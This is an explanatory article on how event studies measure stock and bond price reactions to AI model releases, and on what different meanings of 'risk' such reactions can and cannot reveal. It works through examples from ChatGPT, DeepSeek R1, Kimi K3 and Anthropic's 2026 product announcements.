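# Do financial markets price AI capability announcements as risk signals?

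## How an event study works, and three meanings of risk

Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, AI companies have released major models at a rising pace. Some of these releases have made shares in chipmakers and software firms jump or drop within a day, and economists have reported slower changes in government bond prices. A capability announcement is a public statement or release that shows what an AI system can do, such as a new model, a product launch or a research result. Whether the price changes around such announcements signal risk depends on how one measures them and what one means by risk.

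The usual measuring tool is the event study, which compares an asset's return around an announcement with the return expected without it. MacKinlay (1997), in *Event Studies in Economics and Finance*, traces the method to a 1933 paper on stock splits and dates its modern form to the late 1960s. MacKinlay also reads the US Supreme Court's 1988 decision in *Basic v. Levinson* as implicitly accepting event studies for deciding whether information was material, meaning important to a reasonable investor choosing whether to buy, sell or hold.

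### Only surprises move prices

A share price already reflects what investors expect. Suppose a firm would be worth $100 a share if a certain AI product never appeared and $90 if it did, and investors think the product is 80 percent likely to appear. The share then trades at about $92. On launch day it falls to $90. The product reduces the firm's value by a tenth, but the share falls only 2.2 percent because most of the loss was already in the price. If the developer cancelled the product instead, the share would rise by almost 9 percent. Kothari and Warner (2006), in *Econometrics of Event Studies*, define what an event study measures as the unanticipated impact of an event on the wealth of a firm's investors.

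A small price move is hard to interpret. The new model may have been about as good as investors expected, or it may have been much better but investors had learned this weeks earlier. The capability may also be both new and surprising but have no bearing on the firm's profits, as a large improvement in theorem-proving would do little for the profits of a supermarket chain.

MacKinlay's example shows how much easier this is when someone has recorded the expectation. He sorted 600 quarterly earnings announcements from the 30 firms in the Dow Jones index by how far earnings were above or below analysts' average forecast. Relative to what the market's movement would predict, firms with good news gained 0.97 percent on the announcement day, firms with bad news lost 0.68 percent, and firms that roughly met the forecast barely moved. The good-news firms had also gained 1.0 percent over the preceding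 20 trading days, so about half of their total reaction came before the announcement.

AI releases have no equivalent of analysts' earnings forecasts. The nearest substitute comes from sites such as Metaculus, where volunteers estimate when AI will reach various milestones. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) uses shifts in one Metaculus forecast to sort releases into good and bad news about the pace of progress. This is a much rougher measure than an earnings forecast because it concerns when general AI will arrive, not how good the particular model is.

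### From a return to a test statistic

An event study starts with a date and an event window, the days over which the researcher measures the price change. The window (0,+5) means the day of the announcement and the next five trading days. The researcher then picks an estimation period, commonly 120 or 250 trading days before the window, to learn how the share normally behaves. This period should exclude the event so that the event doesn't affect the estimate of normal behavior.

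Over the estimation period the researcher fits the market model, a straight-line regression:

R = α + βRm + ε

Here R is the share's return on a given day and Rm is the return of a broad market index. The intercept α is the share's average return on a day when the index is unchanged. The slope β is how many percent the share tends to move when the index moves by one percent. The remainder ε is the part of the share's return that the index's movement does not explain, and its standard deviation σ measures how much that part typically varies from day to day.

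Inside the event window, the abnormal return is the actual return minus the model's prediction:

AR = R − (α + βRm)

The cumulative abnormal return (CAR) is the sum of the abnormal returns over the window. To judge whether a CAR over n days is unusual, researchers divide it by σ√n, where σ is the standard deviation of daily abnormal returns. If the event had no effect, this test statistic falls outside ±1.96 only about 5 percent of the time.

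Take an invented payroll-software firm with β = 1.5, α close to zero and σ = 2 percent. An AI company launches an agent that runs payrolls. That day the market falls 1 percent and the firm's shares fall 8 percent. The market's fall accounts for −1.5 percent, which leaves an abnormal return of −6.5 percent and a test statistic of −6.5 / 2 = −3.25. On a normal distribution, a move that large in either direction turns up on about one day in 870. (Real share returns have fatter tails than that, so the true figure is less impressive. MacKinlay describes a test that uses only the rank of the event day among other days, which avoids the problem.)

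Now let the window run on, with unremarkable trading after the first day:

| Day | Market | Predicted | Actual | Abnormal | CAR so far | Test statistic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −1.0% | −1.5% | −8.0% | −6.5% | −6.5% | −3.25 |
| +1 | +0.4% | +0.6% | +1.8% | +1.2% | −5.3% | −1.87 |
| +2 | 0.0% | 0.0% | −0.9% | −0.9% | −6.2% | −1.79 |
| +3 | −0.6% | −0.9% | +0.2% | +1.1% | −5.1% | −1.28 |
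| +4 | +0.2% | +0.3% | −0.4% | −0.7% | −5.8% | −1.30 |
| +5 | +0.8% | +1.2% | +2.0% | +0.8% | −5.0% | −1.02 |

The evidence is strong after one day but disappears after two, because the later days bring no news about payroll agents and only add noise. Even if the firm's abnormal return had been zero on each of the last five days, the six-day statistic would be only −1.33. This accumulation of noise is the main reason economists trust short windows. Kothari and Warner calculate that if an event changes share values by 10 percent on one known day, a sample of six typical US stocks is enough to detect it practically every time. If the same change is spread over six months, a sample of 200 stocks is enough only 65 percent of the time.

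### What goes wrong with AI announcements

Event studies work best on surprises that can be dated precisely. AI announcements often have a precise date, but they may no longer be surprises by then. Developers give some outsiders early access. Andrews and Farboodi note that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had a version of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 seven days before the public did, and that British and American government institutes tested OpenAI's o1 before its release. Traders also pick up hints about timing. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, cites a prediction market on which week GPT-5 would be released, where the odds began to rise on August 3, 2025, four days before the model came out.

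Sometimes the whole announcement leaks early. In March 2026, Fortune (2026) revealed that Anthropic was testing an unreleased model, Claude Mythos, after the company accidentally exposed a draft blog post describing the model's hacking abilities. Shares of CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, two large sellers of security software, fell 7 and 6 percent in one session, according to Webull's *Anthropic Locks Down Claude Mythos Over Hack Risk*. When Anthropic officially announced the model on April 7, CrowdStrike gained 6.2 percent and Palo Alto nearly 5. The April announcement also named both companies as partners with early access to the model, so the two dates carried different news, and neither return measures the effect of the model alone. An event study that used only the April date would make a powerful hacking model look good for security firms.

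The obvious remedy is to start the window earlier, as Andrews and Farboodi do by starting theirs 30 trading days before each release. But a longer window makes the estimate less precise, as the payroll example shows, and a price drift before the event can come from a poor benchmark rather than a leak. Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu (2025), in *Causal Inference in Financial Event Studies*, re-examined what happens to companies that join the S&P 500 index. Their shares appear to climb before the announcement, which many had attributed to trading on advance knowledge, but the climb disappears once the comparison properly accounts for the kinds of shares involved.

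Investors can also react late. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released its cheap reasoning model R1 on January 20, 2025. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, places the main market reaction between January 24 and 27, after usage figures and outside analyses had circulated. Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, fell 17 percent between the market closes on those dates. A two-day window from the release date would have missed this drop. Taboga therefore used market commentary to choose the window and acknowledges that its boundaries are somewhat arbitrary.

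Choosing an announcement because prices moved a lot is reasonable for describing a famous episode, but it makes the usual significance threshold almost meaningless. Someone who looks at ten separate, ordinary days and reports the most extreme one has a 40 percent chance of finding a test statistic beyond ±1.96.

Other news also arrives during the window. Taboga compares the R1 episode with the July 2026 release of Kimi K3 by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and both coincided with an earnings season. The Kimi window also overlapped with a wider fall in semiconductor shares and a renewed escalation of the war between the United States and Iran. Taboga rejects treating the measured decline as an upper bound on the model's effect, because unrelated good news may have offset part of a larger fall.

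Averaging over many announcements should cancel out such accidents if the announcements are independent, but AI releases cluster. The list in Andrews and Farboodi has OpenAI's GPT-5.1 on November 12, 2025, xAI's Grok 4.1 on November 17 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro on November 18. Their 30 release dates span 38 months, or roughly 800 trading days, while 30 windows of 61 trading days add up to 1,830, so the average trading day falls inside more than two windows. Andrews and Farboodi run a regression that splits each day's price change among all the releases whose windows cover it, as does Björkegren. This separates the releases' effects properly only if every release has the same effect, which is implausible for a list that runs from GPT-4 to Grok 1.5.

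Thirty events is also a small sample. MacKinlay tabulates how often a standard test would detect a true effect when σ is 2 percent. The test detects a 2 percent effect only 17 percent of the time with one event, and 99 percent of the time with twenty independent events. If the effect is half a percent, twenty events are enough to detect it only 20 percent of the time. Finding no effect in a handful of AI announcements is therefore weak evidence that there was none. Results from small samples also depend heavily on which events are included. When Björkegren added open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, to a sample of mostly closed ones, the average effect on long-term bond yields went from a clear decline to about zero. Permutation tests and time-shift tests, which compare the result with results from other dates in the same data, help when there are few events,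 but they cannot determine which events to include.

The benchmark deserves more suspicion than it usually gets. An error in β hardly matters on a quiet day. If the payroll firm's true β were 2.0 instead of 1.5, its abnormal return would be −6.0 percent rather than −6.5. On a day when the market falls 6 percent, the same error shifts the result by three percentage points. Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu show that this can produce a false finding. An earlier study found large gains for politically connected firms during the 2008 financial crisis, but the gains disappear when the benchmark is a portfolio built to match the firms' past returns. Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu regard estimates for single firms as case studies, regardless of the test statistic.

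AI announcements can move the market index itself, because the companies that build and supply AI make up a large part of it. Suppose the payroll launch itself made the market fall 1 percent that day. Then the launch caused the payroll firm's full 8 percent fall, and the market model has subtracted part of that effect as background. This type of event study measures how a firm did relative to other firms, so by design it removes most of the effect of investors becoming gloomier or more hopeful about the whole economy.

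### Three things "risk" can mean

A fall in a share price after an AI announcement could reflect displacement risk, the risk that AI takes over the business of existing firms. It could also reflect systematic risk, which investors cannot avoid by diversifying and for which they want extra return. Or it could reflect danger from AI systems to the public. News reports tend to treat these risks as the same, but they would affect prices differently.

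Event studies are best suited to measuring displacement risk. This risk concerns the future profits of identifiable firms, and it should appear as negative abnormal returns for firms whose products AI can replace, relative to firms whose products it cannot. Multiplying a firm's abnormal return by its market value gives a rough dollar estimate of how much expected profit investors have written off. This does not measure harm to the economy, because a payroll firm's lost revenue, for example, may become income for the AI company or savings for businesses that run payrolls.

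An investor who owned both the payroll firm and the AI company would gain on one what was lost on the other, and would have no reason to demand compensation for the risk. But this hedge isn't available when the gains go to people whose companies ordinary shareholders cannot buy into. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) summarises earlier theoretical work which finds that displacement then carries a price of risk, the extra average return that investors earn for holding assets exposed to a risk they cannot diversify away. Displacement risk and systematic risk can overlap in this way, but the first concerns which firms lose, while the second concerns how much extra return investors require to bear the uncertainty.

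A price of risk shows up in average returns over years, so a single day's return is little evidence of it. A change in the price of risk can also look exactly like displacement. A share that pays $5 a year forever is worth $100 if investors require a 5 percent return. If an announcement makes the share seem riskier and they now require 5.5 percent, the price drops to about $91 with no change in expected profits. Andrews and Farboodi write the price of an asset as the expected value of its payments multiplied by the stochastic discount factor, which is the value investors place today on one unit of consumption in a given future state of the world. Share prices move when either part changes, and nobody can separate the two from share prices alone, so Andrews and Farboodi turned to government bonds, whose payments are fixed.

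Average returns over time can also be ambiguous. Borri and colleagues calculate each firm's AI beta, which is how strongly its share price moves with growth in the measured use of AI models. They find that firms with a high AI beta earned higher returns between January 2024 and April 2026. Those returns could be a reward for bearing risk, or they could reflect a run of good surprises, as investors repeatedly raised their expectations of how much AI would help these firms. Borri and colleagues leave both explanations open, and just over two years of data is not enough to choose between them.

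Danger to the public is the kind of risk least connected to prices. Shareholders lose money from a harmful AI system only to the extent that the harm affects the company, through lawsuits, lost customers or new regulation. Some firms should even benefit, since a more dangerous internet should raise demand for security software. Yet security shares fell after the Mythos leak, even though Anthropic's own draft warned of models that could outpace defenders. Digital Today attributed the fall to concern that AI companies' tools would take sales from security vendors. If that is right, the price change reflected expected competition, even though the news was about a dangerous model.

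An event study can barely detect a change in how likely investors think human extinction is. If they came to think it more likely, every distant payment would lose value, because there might be no one left to spend it. Andrews and Farboodi show that the ratio between the prices of two assets that pay out on the same date would not change, since the lower chance of survival reduces both prices by the same proportion. The market model compares one share with an index of other shares, so a fall common to all of them largely cancels out. To detect fear of extinction, researchers have to look at the general level of long-term asset prices, and interest rates are the natural place to start.

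### Companies without a share price

An event study needs a share price to measure. Google's parent company, Alphabet, is listed, but OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were private for most of the period from 2022 to 2026, before Anthropic's move towards a stock-market listing. Researchers have therefore had to use the shares of other companies: suppliers such as Nvidia, investors such as Microsoft and Amazon, listed rivals, and firms that buy AI or compete with it.

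The share price of a company that owns part of an AI lab is a diluted measure of the lab's value. If a listed company worth $2 trillion owns a $100 billion stake in a lab, news that cuts the lab's value by a fifth takes $20 billion, or 1 percent, off the listed company. By MacKinlay's table, with σ at 2 percent, a test on one such event would detect that drop 8 percent of the time, barely above the 5 percent rate of false alarms. Taboga makes a similar point about the big technology companies that held stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic when Kimi K3 came out. Their modest losses are informative but not decisive, because cloud computing and other businesses may have offset a loss on the stake.

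By the summer of 2026, cryptocurrency exchanges offered "pre-IPO futures", contracts tied to the value of companies that had not yet listed. These provided a more direct measure, but one of doubtful quality. Around the release of Kimi K3, the OpenAI contract fell 5.0 percent and the Anthropic contract fell 1.8 percent. Taboga warns that thin trading, the design of these markets and the mix of traders may make the prices less informative.

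Shares in a private lab's suppliers and listed rivals are easier to trade than the lab's own, but their price moves are harder to interpret because these companies' interests differ from the lab's. A model that needs less computing power is good for its developer but may be bad for Nvidia. A safety incident, in which an AI system causes harm or acts against its developer's or user's intentions, might raise a listed rival's share price by sending it the lab's customers, or lower it by putting customers off the whole industry.

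## Stock returns across many model releases

In the best-known stock-market study of an AI launch, *Generative AI and Firm Values* (2023), Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang examined which shares gained after OpenAI launched ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. The study covers only that release, but it compares listed companies across the whole US economy. Later work pools dozens of releases. Researchers who compare groups of firms in this way must first decide which firms AI affects, and the main studies do so by methods that barely agree.

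### Scoring firms by what their workers do

Eisfeldt and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo score each of the 19,265 tasks in O*NET, a US database that breaks occupations down into tasks. A task counted as exposed if a worker with a ChatGPT-like tool could do it in half the time at the same quality. The rubric distinguished gains already possible from those that would need extra software or image processing. Physical work scored zero. The researchers averaged the task scores for each occupation, then used millions of public career profiles to estimate how many of each firm's employees worked in each occupation.

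In a revision with the same title, Eisfeldt, Schubert and colleagues (2024) estimate average exposure at 40 percent for white-collar occupations and 9 percent for blue-collar and service occupations. Industry explains only 31 percent of the differences in exposure between firms, so researchers can also compare more exposed banks with less exposed ones.

Eisfeldt and colleagues then sorted firms into fifths by exposure and weighted each firm by its market value. From November 30 to December 14, 2022, the most exposed fifth beat the least exposed fifth by 0.44 percent a day, or almost 5 percent in total. The gap had no obvious trend before the launch and did not reverse afterwards. It remained when they compared firms within the same industry, left out the technology sector or controlled for whether a firm sold AI products. It was larger for firms that owned a lot of data.

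These gains seem to come mostly from expected savings on labour. O*NET separates an occupation's core tasks from its supplemental ones, and a chatbot that does the core tasks is more likely to replace the worker. Exposure through core tasks had a 75 percent greater effect on share returns than exposure overall. In the following months, employers also cut job postings by about 8 percent more for each standard deviation increase in an occupation's exposure.

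In the 2023 version of their paper, Eisfeldt and colleagues also report that finance and transport shares fell overall, and that in real estate and rental, the more exposed firms did worse than the less exposed ones. They suggest that new entrants might take over those firms' business. The same technology can cut a firm's wage bill or let its customers manage without the firm, and a score for workers' tasks can't be used to tell which effect will be larger.

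The design's weak point is that it covers only one event. The returns of hundreds of firms over the same two weeks are not independent observations. On the day of the launch, the chair of the US Federal Reserve also signalled smaller interest-rate increases, and the S&P 500 rose by about 3 percent. Adjusting for the market and other standard factors removes some of this effect, but may not remove all of it. The researchers also chose the two-week window based on how long Twitter users kept discussing ChatGPT. In the 2023 version, the gap exceeds 9 percent by the end of March 2023, but those four months contain too much other news for that figure to measure the effect of ChatGPT.

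The Atlanta Fed's *The Economic Value of Generative AI* (2026), a transcript of a talk by Schubert, reports that the gap widened again when OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. That makes coincidence less likely. Schubert also expects such jumps to fade as investors start to anticipate new models, so results from 2022 and 2023 may be a poor guide to how shares respond to a release today.

### Sorting firms by how their shares move with AI use

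Borri and colleagues use share prices, rather than task scores, to determine which firms are exposed. Their data come from OpenRouter, a company that routes users' requests to more than 400 models from many developers. The data cover 380 trillion tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, between January 2024 and April 2026. OpenRouter currently handles roughly 2 percent of the world's token use.

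For each week the researchers calculate the growth in tokens, in dollars spent and in active users. They combine the three series into one index, the AI factor, using the weights that capture as much of their joint variation as a single index can (56.5 percent). Then they add this factor to the market model:

R = α + βAI × AI + βm × Rm + ε

Returns are now weekly. Each week, the researchers estimate each firm's AI beta (βAI) from the latest 13 weeks of data, sort about 3,400 stocks into fifths by AI beta, and record the next week's returns. The equity sample covers 108 weeks from March 2024 to March 2026.

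The event study uses 29 releases by five "frontier" developers (Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI) and 36 releases by others. The main results are:

| Period | Return of highest-beta fifth minus lowest |
| --- | --- |
| All weeks | 0.604% a week |
| Weeks without a frontier release | 0.343% a week |
| Weeks without any release on the list | 0.331% a week |
| Window (0,+5) around frontier releases | 1.7% |
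| The same window, after factor adjustment | 0.9% |

The factor adjustment removes the part of the return that six common patterns in share returns would predict. One of these is momentum, the tendency of shares that have recently outperformed to keep outperforming. Momentum matters because the high-beta firms had already risen by about 10 percentage points more than the low-beta firms over most of the previous year. The unadjusted 1.7 percent is significant at the 1 percent level, but the adjusted 0.9 percent is significant only at the 10 percent level.

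Even the 1.7 percent overstates what the releases added. A portfolio that gains 0.604 percent in an average week gains about 0.7 percent in an average stretch of six trading days, so the release windows added roughly one percentage point. From five trading days before the other 36 releases to ten days after, high-beta firms outperformed low-beta firms by about 2 percent, but an average stretch of that length would have produced 1.9 percent. Around frontier releases, high-beta firms outperformed by about 3.5 percent, so only the leading developers' models seem to have made a difference.

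### What the gains outside release weeks imply

A gap of 60.4 basis points a week comes to 31 percent a year before compounding, several times what US shares have historically earned over safe bonds. Investors seem unlikely to have demanded this much just for bearing AI risk, so a good part of the gap probably came from unexpected good news.

When the release weeks are left out, the gap shrinks to 34.3 basis points but stays significant at the 5 percent level. It should have disappeared if all the surprises had come from model releases. Borri and colleagues conclude that an important part of the gap builds up gradually and is not confined to release news. Their averages also imply that the gap averaged at least 1.3 percent in weeks with a frontier release, which made up at most 29 of the 108 weeks. Release weeks therefore probably produced more than half of the total gain in about a quarter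 of the time.

The returns outside release weeks could be a reward for risk, but they could also reflect AI news that arrived in those weeks. Companies publish usage figures and earnings all year round, and testers talk about models before they are released. Shares in the high-beta firms also rise in the days before a frontier release. When that rise falls in the preceding week, it counts as part of an ordinary week, so removing release weeks doesn't remove all the news about releases.

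Borri and colleagues caution that their sample covers an early, fast-moving phase of AI adoption, and that OpenRouter's customers are more likely than AI users in general to be developers or sophisticated users. When the regression controls for semiconductor shares, the gap falls to 35.0 basis points a week, and it is no longer significant after factor adjustment. In China, where investors follow AI closely, the gap was slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

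Thirteen weekly returns are also very few for estimating a beta, and the ranking of firms is strange. Among S&P 500 companies, the advertising-software firm AppLovin has the highest average AI beta and the vaccine maker Moderna has the lowest. The cosmetics company Estée Lauder and the chipmaker AMD are both near the bottom. The average for the technology industry is close to zero. When the researchers translate their betas into exposures for occupations, the correlations with existing task-based measures, including the one used for ChatGPT, are below 0.08 in absolute value. Either investors see effects that the task-based measures miss, or much of the ranking is noise.

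### Why the whole market can stand still

Andrews and Farboodi find almost no reaction in share prices to 30 AI model releases. Government bond yields fell around the releases, but the S&P 500 and Nvidia mostly moved as they would around randomly drawn dates, whether a release brought good or bad news about the pace of AI progress. The exceptions were brief and came weeks before the release.

An index can stay flat after a release even when returns differ widely between its firms. Suppose high-beta firms make up a fifth of an index and gain 0.85 percent, while low-beta firms make up another fifth and lose 0.85 percent. The gap between the two groups is 1.7 percent, but if the other firms' prices don't change, neither does the index. The returns in Borri and colleagues are roughly balanced like this. Over the whole sample, the highest-beta fifth beat the middle fifth by 0.24 percent a week,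 and the lowest-beta fifth trailed it by 0.36 percent. If investors expect AI to move profits from some listed firms to others, share prices can respond strongly to a release without changing the market's total value.

Studying a single share prevents gains at one company from offsetting losses at another, but reactions to different releases can still cancel out. Some models raise expected demand for Nvidia's chips and others lower it, so Nvidia's average return across releases can be near zero even if each release moves its share price.

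The 61-day windows that Andrews and Farboodi use make matters worse. Nvidia's 17 percent fall after DeepSeek's R1 lies inside the windows of five releases by Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic, even though the main sample doesn't include DeepSeek. If Nvidia's shares typically vary by 3 percent a day, the average return over thirty such windows would have a standard error of more than 4 percent even if the windows never overlapped. The study could easily miss a true effect of 5 percent on Nvidia. The result rules out little beyond a very large, consistent stock market response to new models.

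### Buying AI shares as insurance

The natural explanation for a rise in AI companies' shares after a release is that investors have become more hopeful. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) suggests that some buyers may instead fear that AI will take their income, and buy AI shares because they would pay off if that happened.

Chen, an economist at the US Federal Reserve Board, wrote the paper's specification and preface, and AI agents produced the rest. Chen warns that one proposition, about when households would want to block AI development, is wrong as written. The hedging mechanism builds on 2012 work by Gârleanu, Kogan and Panageas.

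In the model, there is a small chance each year of a sudden leap in AI. If it happens, total consumption rises by 50 percent, but the typical household's share of it halves, so the household consumes 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 of what it did before. Because the household is poorer, it values an extra dollar (1/0.75)⁴, or about 3.2, times as much as before, given the risk aversion assumed in the paper.

AI companies pay 15 percent of all dividends before the leap and 32 percent after it, when total dividends are 50 percent larger. Their dividends therefore grow to 3.2 times the earlier level, while other companies' dividends grow to only 1.2 times. For each dollar of dividends before the leap, an AI share provides about 10 dollars of value to the household afterward, while a share in another company provides just under 4 dollars. Chen finds that with a 1 percent chance of such a leap each year, AI shares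 cost roughly twice as much per dollar of dividends as other shares.

A release that made investors think the leap more likely would raise the price of AI shares relative to others, even though the typical investor, while optimistic about AI companies' dividends, expects the leap to lower their own living standards. In the model, a higher chance of extinction would instead narrow the price gap between AI shares and others, because it makes AI shares less valuable as insurance.

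According to Chen, most of the extra value of listed AI shares would disappear if ordinary investors could also buy founders' stakes and shares in private AI companies. Anthropic filed confidentially for a stock-market listing in June 2026, and the listing could test this claim. If Chen is right, ordinary investors should pay less for listed substitutes once they can buy shares in such companies. But a fall in the substitutes' prices could also just mean that investors sold them to buy the new shares.

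The evidence so far does not favour the hedging story. Insurance usually costs money on average, so shares that people hold as insurance should earn low returns, but the high-beta firms in Borri and colleagues' study earned high ones. The hedging story could still hold if fear of displacement grew during those two years, because growing demand for insurance pushes up its price and gives early buyers a gain. However, these returns are a poor test of the theory either way, because a firm with a high AI beta is not necessarily an AI company. Expedia, for example, ranks near the top.

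### Who gains and who loses

Private AI companies could also capture much of the value that a release creates. Peterson (2026), in *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?*, calculates how much revenue would justify the valuations at which investors bought stakes in OpenAI ($852 billion in March 2026) and Anthropic ($965 billion in May). The two companies would together need $2.79 trillion of annual revenue after ten years if investors require a return of 15 percent a year and the cash margin reaches 25 percent. They would need $733 billion if investors require 10 percent and the margin reaches 40 percent.

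Some of that money would be new spending, but some would have to come out of wages or the sales of existing firms. Peterson also documents AI developers' plans to earn money beyond selling access to models, such as through partnerships in drug development and robotics. These plans would bring them into more of the markets where listed firms now earn their profits. The gains might also go to firms that own factories or distribution networks, or to consumers through lower prices.

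Researchers can check whether share prices correctly identify the firms that AI will change by looking at what those firms do later. In *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market*, Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues (2026) estimate each firm's "agentic beta", which measures how strongly its shares move with growth in the use of AI agents, models that carry out tasks in several steps with external software. They then follow 34.8 million job postings by listed companies. Firms whose shares respond more positively to agent use later hire less. An agentic beta one standard deviation higher is associated with 2.11 percent slower growth in postings over the next six months. The researchers found no such relation before Anthropic released version 2.0 of its coding agent Claude Code in September 2025, but afterward the slowdown was 4.73 percent. The slowdown is concentrated in non-senior jobs.

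This makes it less likely that such betas are pure noise. It also fits the ChatGPT result, since investors again seem to favour firms that can operate with fewer workers. The broader AI beta, however, does not predict job postings once the agentic beta is in the regression, but it is associated with higher capital spending. This affects how to interpret returns around releases, because a firm whose shares rise with AI use may be about to save on wages or to invest more.

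Measuring how exposed a firm's products are to displacement requires a different method from measuring how exposed its workers' tasks are. *Measuring Creative Destruction* (Kakhbod, Kogan and colleagues, 2026) compares the technology that a firm describes in its annual report with other firms' patents. It separates innovation that competes with the firm's products from innovation that makes its production methods obsolete. Higher scores on the combined measure are associated with lower profits, revenue and employment. The measure covers innovation in general, and because it relies on patents, it would miss an AI model that a developer releases online without patenting it.

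Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues report that Green, Li and Papanikolaou (2026) found that firms whose products are easy to deliver digitally underperformed around the launch of plugins for Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. After ChatGPT's release, investors had rewarded firms whose employees did work that a chatbot could speed up, but by the plugin launch they were marking down firms whose customers might buy that work from an AI company instead.

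## Announcements that moved whole sectors in 2025 and 2026

On a few days, a single announcement cut the value of large companies by 10% or more, which averages over dozens of releases don't show. The biggest such moves of 2025 and 2026 followed two Chinese models, DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3, and a series of Anthropic products for office work, software security and old computer systems. Each time, investors were worried about lost profits. Which shares fell usually shows whose profits they were worried about, but it is much harder to tell whether they were right.

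### Cheaper AI or one more supplier

DeepSeek's R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on tests of mathematical and scientific reasoning, but its price stood out. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1-preview. DeepSeek also put the computing cost of training the underlying base model at about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and test runs, compared with estimates of $79 million for GPT-4 and $192 million for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra. Taboga points out that most of the figures about DeepSeek came from the company itself and that later analyses cast doubt on them.

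If companies could build a leading model for so little, they might need far fewer chips than analysts had assumed. Taboga describes this as news about AI's production function, meaning how much computing power is needed to produce a given amount of AI.

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and it ranked third on an index of general ability compiled by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. Moonshot charged $15 per million tokens of output, half of what OpenAI charged for GPT-5.6 Sol. But because Kimi K3 uses many tokens to reach an answer, running the index's full set of tests cost only 29 percent less than with GPT-5.6 Sol, and almost four times as much as with xAI's Grok 4.5. So customers had another company to buy from, at a price not much below the going rate, and investors had no new reason to think that AI would need fewer chips.

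The price changes, from Taboga, fit this difference:

| | DeepSeek R1 (January 24–27, 2025) | Kimi K3 (July 15–17, 2026) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| World semiconductor shares | −12.0% | −6.7% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Microsoft | −2.1% | −0.5% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| Zhipu AI | not yet listed | −35.1% |
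| MiniMax | not yet listed | −17.1% |

The S&P 500 lost 1.5 percent both times, but the losses were spread differently across companies. Nvidia made up 6 to 7 percent of the index in January 2025, so its fall alone accounts for more than 1 of the 1.5 percentage points. Meta, a major chip buyer, gained a little, as one would expect if investors thought AI had become cheaper to produce. In July 2026 Nvidia fell less than the main US index of chip shares, which lost 5.8 percent. The biggest losers were Zhipu and MiniMax, two Chinese developers with little to sell besides their own models. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 had been the highest-scoring open-weight model until Kimi K3 appeared.

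Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi also develop good open-weight models, yet their shares moved by between −1.3 and +3.9 percent. Taboga attributes this to their other assets. Customers usually buy a working AI service, which requires computing capacity, other software, technical support and a contract as well as a model. A conglomerate that has all of these can even benefit when good models become common, while a company that sells only the model loses its one advantage. This explanation is plausible, but two badly hit companies are weak evidence for it, and it does not explain why Alphabet, which has as many of these assets as anyone, fell 6.5 percent while Alibaba barely moved.

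Investors took a week to react to R1, and DeepSeek had published the $5.6 million figure a month before Nvidia's fall, in its December 27, 2024 report on the base model. Investors may have reasonably waited for usage figures and outside analyses, since a developer's claim about its own costs is weak evidence until other people have used the model and examined it. They may also have ignored the news until everyone was talking about it, and daily prices aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. When Kimi K3 came out eighteen months later, prices moved almost at once.

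Taboga calls the figures descriptive because they are raw price changes between two closing dates. He doesn't subtract the change that the market's movement would predict or try to separate each model's effect from other news. For a rough adjustment, suppose Nvidia's β is 2 and its abnormal returns have a standard deviation of 3 percent a day. The S&P 500's fall then accounts for 3 percentage points of Nvidia's loss in each window. The remaining loss in the R1 window is 14.0 percent over one trading day, a large abnormal fall with a test statistic of about −4.7. In the Kimi K3 window, the remaining loss is 1.6 percent over two trading days, with a test statistic of about −0.4. A fall of that size is ordinary and provides no real evidence that investors changed their minds about Nvidia.

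### Chip demand after R1

Demand for chips did not fall after R1. According to Taboga, Nvidia's revenue rose from $44 billion in the three months to April 2025 to $82 billion in the same period of 2026. Weekly use on OpenRouter rose from 0.53 trillion tokens in the week of R1's release to 58 trillion in July 2026. The market share of the four leading US developers' closed models fell from 64 to 23 percent, but use of those models grew almost fortyfold.

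Taboga sees this as an example of the Jevons paradox, in which people use more of a resource once they can use it more efficiently. Cheaper tokens made more tasks worth giving to an AI model, and reasoning models and agents also used more tokens per task. Within days of releasing Kimi K3, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions because it didn't have enough computing power to serve everyone who wanted one.

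Nvidia's revenue growth doesn't by itself show that investors made a mistake in January 2025, because its share price before R1 already reflected an expectation of rapid growth. If investors had expected quarterly revenue of $90 billion by April 2026 and R1 led them to expect $80 billion, then $82 billion would have proved them roughly right. Demand might also have grown for reasons unrelated to cheap models. The later figures do contradict the fear that efficient models would shrink the market for chips within about a year.

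### Anthropic's announcements in early 2026

A year after R1, investors turned their attention to software companies. On January 12, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Cowork, an agent for office work. According to Asianet Newsable, it can do tasks such as turning screenshots into a spreadsheet or scattered notes into a report. Anthropic added eleven plugins on January 30. Each plugin gives Cowork the instructions, tools and data for one kind of work, such as legal review or sales, according to ITPro's *Why Anthropic sent software stocks into freefall*.

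An agent like this could hurt a software company in several ways. Many software companies charge for each user, so a customer that needs fewer employees to do the same work buys fewer licences. A customer might also use AI to write its own replacement for the software. Or employees might do all their work through Claude and hardly notice which programs run behind it, which would make those programs easier to replace.

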